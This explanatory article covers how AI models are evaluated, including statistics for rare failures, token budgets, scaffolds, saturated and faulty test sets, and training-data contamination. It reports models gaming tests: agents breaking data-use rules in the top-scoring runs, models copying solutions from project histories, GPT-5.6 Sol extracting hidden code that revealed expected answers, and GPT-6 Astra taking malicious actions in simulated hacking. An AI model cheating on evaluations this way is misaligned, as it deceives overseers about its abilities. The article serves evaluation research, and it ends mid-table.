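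In the larger experiment, three tasks from each test set reproduced its ranking of the models with an average correlation of 0.92, partly because the models ranged so widely, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, the correlation was only 0.75. Once Shi and colleagues had picked 12 test sets, the ranking on each remaining set had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the ranking on one of the 12. But a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation in ranks unexplained (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

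Scores on specialised tests such as LabBench, which covers laboratory biology, were hard to predict from scores on the other tests. StrongReject, which tests how models respond to forbidden requests, also provided information that the others did not. Cybersecurity, biology and refusals are all central to safety testing, so a developer would be taking a serious risk if it dropped these tests because general scores seemed to cover them.

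### A good ranking can't answer most safety questions

All these methods try to keep models in the right order, which is enough for a leaderboard or for choosing between two scaffolds. Before a release, though, the developer needs to know whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and a test that correctly ranks it first of 40 models may not show that.

If a model scores 75% on 100 tasks, the margin of error is 8.5 points, so its true score could be above or below a threshold of 80%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 290 tasks. OpenAI's test of tacit biological knowledge has an 80% threshold but only 60 questions, so a score near the threshold has a margin of about 10 points, and refusals complicate the result further.

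The mid-difficulty filter is especially unsuitable here. If earlier models could never carry out a certain attack, the filter drops the test for it, and testers won't notice when a new model succeeds for the first time. A big jump in ability also makes the old pass rates obsolete. Ndzomga recommends running the full test set in that case, but testers may not recognise the jump if it affects only the tasks they dropped.

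Rare behaviour is even harder to measure with few runs. If a model does something dangerous at a rate r, the probability that n independent runs show no case is (1 − r)^n. This probability falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/r, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure | Cost at $1.84 per run |
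|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $552 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $5,520 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $55,200 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | $552,000 |

These figures are for one behaviour under one set of conditions. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% separately for 50 behaviours would take 1.5 million runs and cost about $2.8 million. If a single failure occurs, testers would need about 47,000 runs in total instead of 30,000, with no further failures.

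Even a low failure rate matters when many people use a model. At a million tasks a day, 0.01% would mean 100 failures daily. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point to much stricter targets in other industries. The highest level of one international standard for safety systems requires a probability of dangerous failure below 0.001%, and the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing alone could hardly establish that an AI model's failure rate is that low.

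The rule of three also assumes that the runs are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the model. If testers run 100 scenarios 300 times each and see no failures in the 30,000 runs, up to 3% of all similar scenarios could still be dangerous, because the testers sampled only 100 of them. Similarly, in the variance formula, more attempts per task don't reduce the error from having too few tasks.

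Testers can find rare failures with fewer runs by choosing situations that make them more likely. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, for example, GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions in 12% of samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access. At that rate, 30 samples would have had a 98% chance of revealing at least one case, although the rate can't be used to estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary work.

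### What a single attempt leaves out

If each task is attempted only once, an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks will score about the same as one that has a 60% chance of solving each task. A company could safely use the first agent for the tasks it always solves, but would have to check everything the second one did.

An agent's score can fall sharply when testers count only the tasks it solves on every attempt. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites results from τ-bench, a customer-service test, in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. If each attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would have been only 1.7% (0.6^8). The agent was therefore reliable on some tasks and much less reliable on others.

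Rabanser and colleagues studied this more widely, testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on τ-bench and GAIA, a test of general assistants. Each model attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where possible. The team also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail, and changed details such as date formats. If each variation ran once, each model would need 12 attempts per task in total.

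One of their 12 measures is outcome consistency. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four attempts out of five, and 0 if it succeeds in exactly half. With five attempts, the measure slightly overstates consistency because p can't be exactly one half, so a task with a true success rate of 50% will get an average value of 0.2 instead of 0.

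Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but some did noticeably worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. The study used only two test sets, with one scaffold for each, so these results may not hold for agents in general. But they do show that testers can't infer reliability from accuracy, so a developer that cuts repeated runs loses information that no other test provides.

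Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare catastrophes. They separately report how often agents break rules and how much harm results.

Repeated runs can also expose cheating that a few attempts would miss. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding the runs that broke the rules lowered the best AUC from 0.829 to 0.770. At that rate, three runs would have had only a 9% chance of including a violation, which might then have looked like the best result.

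### Expensive tests only when cheap ones raise concern

Developers can also save money by testing in stages. Anthropic, for example, can skip uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier. Suppose a set of automated tests costs $5,000, a full study with human experts costs $200,000, and one model in five needs the study. The average cost per model is then $45,000, compared with $200,000 if every model gets the full study.

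Using cheap tests to decide which models get the full study works only if those tests seldom miss a dangerous model. If they flag 90% of the models that the full study would find dangerous, the other 10% go undetected, however good the full study is. The trigger for a full study should therefore be low enough to cause some unnecessary studies. It should also depend on tests of the risk in question, not on a general index.

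Small improvements can add up unnoticed. If a company orders a full study only when a model scores 5 points higher than its predecessor, four successive gains of 4 points would add up to 16 points without triggering a study. Comparing each new model with the last one that had a full study would prevent this, because the second gain would bring the total to 8 points and trigger a new study.

Testers can also work in stages within a single test set when checking whether a model reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 80% and a model solves 30% of the first 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 13 points, so testers can stop. If it solves 75%, it is too close to the threshold and they have to continue. Testers who check the results repeatedly need wider margins for the early checks, or chance results will make them stop too often. This approach keeps the main advantage of Flash-HELM, testing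 most where the answer is uncertain, but judges uncertainty by the model's position relative to the threshold instead of its rank.

### Sharing the results of expensive runs

Organisations often pay to run nearly the same tests as one another because they publish only final scores. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who work on AI evaluation, is trying to change this with a project called Every Eval Ever. The project provides a common format for results, along with programs that convert logs from HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness into that format. Dozens of contributors have added results to its public collection.

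*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, which promotes the project, claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. That seems exaggerated, because using every result twice would at most halve the total cost. The mid-difficulty filter saves about that much on agent tests, and shortening question sets saves far more.

The methods for shortening tests also depend on shared logs. Anchor questions and the mid-difficulty filter both require results for every model on every task, and Ndzomga could study agent tests only because HAL and Terminal-Bench publish theirs. He recommends that others release a simple table with one row for each combination of agent and task. Shi and colleagues have published the full record of their rollouts, which other researchers can use to look for redundant or broken tasks without paying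 for more computing.

A new model, however, has no public results before its release. Shared logs can supply scores for older models and help testers choose tasks, provided the scaffold, token budget and scoring are the same. But the developer still has to pay for every rollout of the new model. It may also have good reason to keep some logs private, since a transcript of a successful cyberattack or a detailed answer about a pathogen could help someone cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

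## How hard should each test push the model?

An agent may fail a task because the task is beyond the model's ability, or because the agent ran out of tokens, lost track of its earlier work or had only one chance to submit an answer. A failure therefore only shows that the model didn't manage the task under those conditions. Because a success does show that the model can do the task, barring a lucky guess or a faulty scorer, a capability score is a lower bound on ability. Elicitation raises that bound towards the true value.

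Better elicitation on one dimension uses money that testers could spend on the others. Suppose a developer has $18,400, enough for 200 rollouts on each of 50 dimensions at HAL's average price of $1.84. If it gives agents far more tokens on the five most dangerous dimensions, at $10 per rollout, those five cost $10,000 instead of $1,840. The remaining $8,400 pays for only about 101 rollouts on each of the other 45, and the margin of error on each of those 45 scores grows from 6.9 points to almost 10.

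### What happened when AISI raised the token cap

The $10 is a real price from hacking tests that AISI ran alongside similar ones by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cybersecurity abilities. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, March 2026) reports that AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular let them take up to 1,000 turns. That much text doesn't fit into a model's context window, the amount it can take in at once, so AISI used compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary.

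Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. That budget is 25 times larger, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

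AISI then extended the work to other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, from May 2025 to March 2026, on five test sets. All six models used the same simple scaffold and a high level of reasoning effort. They could submit up to 999 answers per rollout, though a second model ended the rollout if they kept repeating themselves. In half of the rollouts, the model was told whether each answer was right. The experiment included five rollouts per task in each condition, nearly 24,000 in total.

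The table shows how much scores rose when the token budget increased from the largest that published tests typically allow to AISI's cap. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Test set | Tasks | Typical budget | AISI's cap | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
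| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work in a terminal) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The gain on Terminal-Bench was small mostly because the increase in tokens was small, from 7.3 million to 10 million. Scores were still rising for all six models at the cap. On HealthBench, by contrast, 625 times as many tokens barely changed the scores. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since each of the 12 tasks is worth 8 points and the gains varied widely between models.

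The study also used AISI's earlier results from two hacking tests. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### Retries, feedback and parallel attempts

A larger budget helps only if the agent has a way to use it. Allowing several submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points, with the smallest gain on FrontierMath and the largest on Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, extra submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether its answers were right and 9 points when it didn't.

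Whether testers should tell a model if its attempts are succeeding depends on the risk. A hacker can see whether an attack has worked, so a cyber test with this feedback is realistic. Someone following a model's instructions for making a pathogen may get no clear sign of success or failure for weeks, so a test that immediately tells the model which answers are correct would overstate how much help the model could give.

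Testers can also divide the tokens among several independent attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues split the 5 million tokens for each exam question into ten attempts, at least one attempt succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 42% for one long attempt. On FrontierMath, the split raised the average only from 63% to 65%, and the three newest models did slightly worse with it. A long proof or program needs many consecutive steps, and ten short attempts may all stop before the end. The figures for parallel attempts also apply only if someone can pick out the correct answer afterwards.

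### A higher cap makes progress look faster

Later models solved tasks that earlier ones could not, and solved them more reliably, but their improvement in token efficiency was less consistent. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving with larger token budgets. A low token cap therefore hides more of a new model's ability than of an old one's.

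AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how the token cap affects a model's time horizon in hacking, defined here as the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the strongest models from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

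This is probably because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 hacking tasks from AISI and 211 software tasks from METR, the fewest tokens used in any successful run increased with the time a person would need for the task. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, and a one-hour task took millions. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where new models would outperform older ones.

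The 14-hour estimate deserves some caution because it is an extrapolation. The longest task in the collection took 12 hours, according to an earlier AISI analysis. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, which a rising average doesn't show.

### Why did more reasoning not help in HAL?

These results need not contradict HAL's finding that higher reasoning effort often did not improve accuracy, because reasoning effort and token caps are different settings. Effort controls how much a model thinks before each step, while the cap limits the whole rollout. McFadyen and colleagues kept effort high throughout and gave the models room to continue, retry and correct themselves, which an agent can't do if it only thinks longer before one final answer.

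The scoring may also explain some of the difference. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, so a longer rollout could raise the score but never lower it. When only a single final answer counts, a model can also lose credit by replacing a correct solution with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission in rollouts without feedback, solve rates fell on most test sets. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Larger budgets still produced gains, so scoring can't be the whole explanation.

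HAL's 2025 paper also tested older models, and AISI and Irregular saw the ability to use very large budgets mainly in models from November 2025 onwards. The type of task matters too, because extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Because HAL ran most combinations only once, it could easily have missed a small benefit. To find out which explanation matters most, testers would have to vary effort and the token cap separately on the same models and tasks.

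### Score as a function of spending

In a July 2026 note, METR treats an agent's score as a function of the money, tokens or time used to run it. Most published results give the score at one fixed budget. Testers can also choose a target score and find the smallest budget that reaches it, which is useful for tracking how quickly the budget needed for an ability falls. This measure has no finite value for a model that never reaches the target.

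Suppose model A scores 40% with a budget of $1 per task and gains 5 points each time the budget increases tenfold. Model B scores 25% with $1 but gains 15 points per tenfold increase.

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 25% |
| $10 | 45% | 40% |
| $100 | 50% | 55% |
| $1,000 | 55% | 70% |

The lines cross at about $32 per task, so a tester who spends $10 per task will rank A first and one who spends $100 will rank B first. If testers instead compare the cost of reaching a fixed score, the ranking depends on the score they choose. A reaches 45% for $10, compared with $22 for B, but B needs only $215 to reach 60%, while A would need $10,000.

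Many testers try to avoid this problem by raising the budget until the score stops improving. That works for HealthBench, where the curve levels off early. It fails for A and B because neither curve levels off within the range shown, so any stopping point is arbitrary. In such cases, METR suggests reporting how much the score rises with spending, which here is 5 points per tenfold increase for A and 15 for B. Readers also need the starting scores, since the slopes alone would make B look better at every budget.

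Another option in METR's note is to assign a dollar value to each percentage point of the score and subtract the cost of achieving it. If each point is worth $1 per task, the best budget is about $2 for A and $7 for B, and A leads by 39.5 to 30.7 points after costs. At $10 per point, the best budgets are about $22 and $65, and B leads by 45.7 to 44.5. In a safety test, the relevant value is what success is worth to an attacker, which could be far more than an ordinary customer would pay.

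Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose attempts under a low budget cap cost $1 on average and succeed 1% of the time, so each success costs $100. If a medium cap raises the average cost to $5 and the success rate to 20%, a success costs $25. If a high cap raises them to $20 and 25%, a success costs $80. AISI recommends looking for the budget at which cost per success is lowest, beyond which much of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. For a dangerous capability, though, that budget may be too low. Testers would miss tasks that the model can solve only in long runs, which a determined attacker might be willing to pay for.

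METR (2026) also compares agents with people, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than agents. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, METR estimates that each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to The Decoder, some models had horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole project. The most recent models in the experiment were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so newer ones may do better. If an agent outperformed people at every budget, there would be no crossover point, and METR would instead compare what agents and people cost to reach the same score.

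All these measures need the whole curve, which is harder to get than a single score. Testers can run an agent once with a large budget and record when it succeeds, as AISI did, or run it separately at each budget. The two methods may give different curves, because an agent that knows it has little of its budget left could choose a quicker strategy.

### One model, two scores on the same day

The scaffold can matter even more than the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation that come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

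On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of results for the new model. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and summarises long conversations. (ARC Prize calls both of them harnesses.)

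| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

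Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard scaffold at maximum effort. The better results also cost less. With the standard scaffold, Astra cost the least to run at maximum effort, probably because it needed fewer steps. Lowering the reasoning effort to save money would therefore have raised the cost and worsened the score.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the standard scaffold held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of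 the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

Comparing scores from different scaffolds can greatly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which is still a huge improvement over Sol but does not show mastery of the games.

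### Seven scaffolds and ten models

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case because memory is so important in its games. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw, on everyday work. It ran each scaffold with ten models on 274 tasks, such as updating records or repairing software, and with seven of the models on 26 tasks that involved images or other media. Programs checked the finished files and gave partial credit, but an agent that leaked sensitive data or took a prohibited action got zero.

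No scaffold was best for every model. For nine of the ten models, scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points on the 274 tasks. The gap for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, was 39.2 points. With a scaffold called Goose, Qwen often tried to call file-reading tools that weren't available and didn't switch to the ones that were. Other models could read the files with Goose, so the poor result came from the combination of Qwen and Goose.

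The best scaffold also depends on what counts as success. Across all tasks and models, OpenCode had the highest average score, 66.3%, at $0.24 per task. OpenClaw scored 65.5% but completed slightly more tasks in full, at $0.15 per task. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot, another scaffold, cost three times as much as OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks, 24.8% compared with 31.0%.

Yao and colleagues ran each of the 20,454 combinations of task, model and scaffold only once, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If seven equally good scaffolds each completed about 28% of their own independently chosen set of 274 tasks, the standard error of each rate would be 2.7 points, and the best and worst would differ by about 7 points on average by chance. The difference due to chance should be smaller here because all seven scaffolds had the same tasks. The largest gap between scaffolds in full completion, 16.1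 points for Qwen, is therefore probably real, but many of the smaller gaps may not be.

A fairer check is to choose a scaffold on some tasks and test the choice on others. When Yao and colleagues did this, giving each model its own scaffold raised the rate of full completion by 2.5 to 2.7 points over using one scaffold for all models, and the average score changed by less than 0.2 points. Much of the apparent advantage of picking the best scaffold for each model disappeared on new tasks.

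Specialised scaffolds don't always outperform general ones, either. METR (2026) compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI developed for software work. Neither product gave the models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, a longer time horizon.

### Standard or tailored?

Testers need a standard setup to follow progress over time, because if they improve the scaffold along with each new model, they can't tell how much of the gain came from the model. This is one reason AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks hacking ability over the long term, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Without the cap, AISI found success rates so high that it could no longer calculate time horizons. But the cap also makes progress look slower, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations over the same wide range of budgets.

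Even a standard setup isn't equally fair to every model. At the prices Yao and colleagues list, 2.5 million tokens of new input cost $10 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.50 for the smaller Luna, so an equal token cap lets testers spend 20 times as much on Sol as on Luna. A general scaffold can also suit one company's models better than another's, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest. Readers often can't tell whether two published scores used the same limits. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources and found that 42 gave no token budget.

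Testers should tailor the setup and use a generous budget when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because people who want to misuse the model will do the same. A score from a standard setup that falls far below the threshold may only mean that the scaffold was poor. Making several attempts also helps. In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, three runs were too few to rank the agents, but keeping the best of the three results that followed the rules reliably gave a better program than a single run.

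Tailoring a scaffold to a model takes engineers' time, and the result depends on their skill. If a developer spends a month on the scaffold for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, the results are a poor comparison of the models. Testers who only want to know whether a model is near a threshold can accept this unevenness, since they don't need a ranking. A company choosing an agent for its staff should test agents with the scaffold and spending limit it plans to use.

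ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows which scaffold produced each one. A developer could do the same on a larger scale by testing every dimension with a standard setup and reserving tailored tests for the few that could stop a release.

Testers can also estimate high-budget performance without giving every rollout a high budget. Suppose 500 rollouts under a low cap cost $500 and 350 succeed, a score of 70%. Continuing all 150 failures under a high cap might cost $15 each, or $2,250 in total. If testers save the state of each rollout, they can continue a random sample of 40 failures for $600 instead. If eight of those succeed, the estimated score at the high cap is 76% (70% plus a fifth of the remaining 30%). Sampling 40 failures adds a margin of error of about 4 points, assuming the rollouts are independent. The estimate is accurate enough to show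 whether a larger budget matters, and if it is close to a threshold, testers can continue the other 110 failures.

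## When does a score stop measuring what it claims to measure?

A large budget and a good scaffold don't help much if the test no longer works. Models may have become too good for it, its tasks may contain mistakes, or its answers may have been in the training data. The model may also cheat, or behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The test harness still produces a score in all these cases, so testers have to look for the fault.

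### Saturation

A saturated test set no longer separates the best models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), gives results for five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two science tests. The five scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and between 21.4% and 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index the day after the launch, saying that models had saturated it.

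A test can saturate well below 100%. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, its test of medical advice, is approaching a "noise ceiling", where the remaining differences between models mostly reflect chance and grading errors. The Astra system card lists HealthBench scores between 55.8 and 58.3 for five OpenAI models. On the newer HealthBench Professional, the same models range from 51.8 to 64.7, and gains on that test have predicted gains on other internal tests much better than HealthBench gains have.

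When scores are this close, the scoring method can decide which model ranks higher. Longer medical answers meet more of the graders' criteria, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points on HealthBench for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds 2.99 for every 500 below. Before this adjustment, Astra scored 56.9 and the older GPT-5.5 scored 58.4. Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters and gained 1.4 points, while GPT-5.5's averaged 2,313 and lost 1.9, which put Astra ahead by 58.3 to 56.5.

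Safety tests saturate too. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt-injection tests for this reason and is also replacing two older biology tests. A test for a dangerous capability is useful mainly because a low score can be evidence that a model lacks the ability. Once every new model scores near the top, the test loses that use, and it can't show how much more the models can do.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly this can happen. Its research-level problems can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The technology site QbitAI reports that the best score was about 5% at the benchmark's launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%, with correct answers to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

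Reasoning tests have usually consisted of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in a few hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that test builders now have to give up at least one of these features. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives up the last one. It consists of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026, and a model has to submit a proof that a computer can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, one run can cost up to $20,400. Astra solved two problems (3%). Such a test leaves plenty of room for progress, but it can't rank models that solve none of the problems.

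### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real bugs in public software projects. The model is given the code and a description of the bug. Its fix counts only if it passes hidden tests, which the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

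In about 49 of the 82 tasks, the hidden tests required details that the instructions left open. To pass one task, a model had to create a function called "get_annotation", a name the instructions never mentioned. In about 26 others, the tests also checked for features outside the task. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the apparent slowdown in progress may have come more from the faulty tasks than from the models. Because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 often failed, the audit was better at finding tasks that were too strict than ones that were too lenient.

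OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one.

| Test set | Tasks in the set | Tasks found faulty | Share of the set |
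|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | About 82 (only 138 audited) | At least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, agents and researcher | 731 | 200 | 27.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 249 | 34.1% |
| FrontierMath, all tiers | 350 | 147 | 42% |

Some faults can raise the score. For 9.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests would let an incomplete solution pass. The other 24.7% mostly had tests that were too strict or instructions that were vague or misleading. If models could never pass those tasks, no score could exceed 75.3%, but the best score was 80.3%. Unless the engineers judged too harshly, models must have passed some of them by guessing the missing details or remembering the original solution. These faults may also help explain why AISI found almost no benefit from larger token budgets on SWE-Bench Pro, since more tokens don't help with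 a task that rejects correct answers.

The figures for FrontierMath come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which records a major update on 12 June 2026 that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. A month earlier, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and a full human review followed. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems had errors. If all 19 errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong, the highest possible score was 62%. In that case, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was closer to the maximum than it looked, and part of the later jump to 97.6% came from the corrections.

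These reviews take a lot of expert time. If each review took an hour and cost $100, the 828 or more reviews of SWE-bench Verified would have cost at least $82,800, and the 1,430 reviews of SWE-Bench Pro would have cost $143,000. Running a model once on SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars. OpenAI had also paid for about 5,100 expert reviews when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but the faults remained.

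Faulty problems are easier to repair if testers keep the models' answers. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that in one case only the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI could rescore the stored answers. When the question itself is wrong, every model has to attempt the corrected version.

A sound test set can still give wrong scores if testers run it with the wrong settings. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration. The launch announcement gives Astra 63.4 on HealthBench Professional, and the corrected card gives 64.7, which widens its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 to 4.2 points. Testers can catch some of these mistakes by rerunning an older model whose score they already know.

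### Answers in the training data

Contamination means that a model saw a test's questions or answers during training. Tests built from public material are especially prone to it, and the projects behind SWE-bench Verified are widely used as training data. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information from the project's release notes about when the setting was added.

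OpenAI then checked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks. For one task, Gemini needed only the identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points they gained from having seen them.

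Contamination makes faulty tasks more harmful. When the hidden tests require an unstated detail, a skilled model that has never seen the task will probably fail, while a weaker one that remembers the solution can pass. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute saturation both to better models and to training on test data. A score near 100% therefore doesn't prove that a model has mastered the skill.

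One check is to use tasks newer than the training data. The software flaws in ExploitBench had been public for some time, so OpenAI built a second version with flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. The new version also separates the two models more clearly, with a gap of 33.5 percentage points instead of 21.5.

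Testers can also compare a model's scores on public tasks with its scores on tasks they have kept secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for scoring in the old version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, OpenAI has all the problems but not all the solutions, and the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant, and with so few problems the comparisons could detect only a very large effect.

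Artificial Analysis now uses more private test sets and gives them more weight. Keeping a test private protects it from contamination but makes mistakes harder to find, because fewer people can examine the tasks. FrontierMath was mostly private, and 42% of its problems had errors.

### Cheating

A model can also find the answer inside the test environment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories instead of doing the tasks.

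In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, depended mainly on how METR counted cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

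| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
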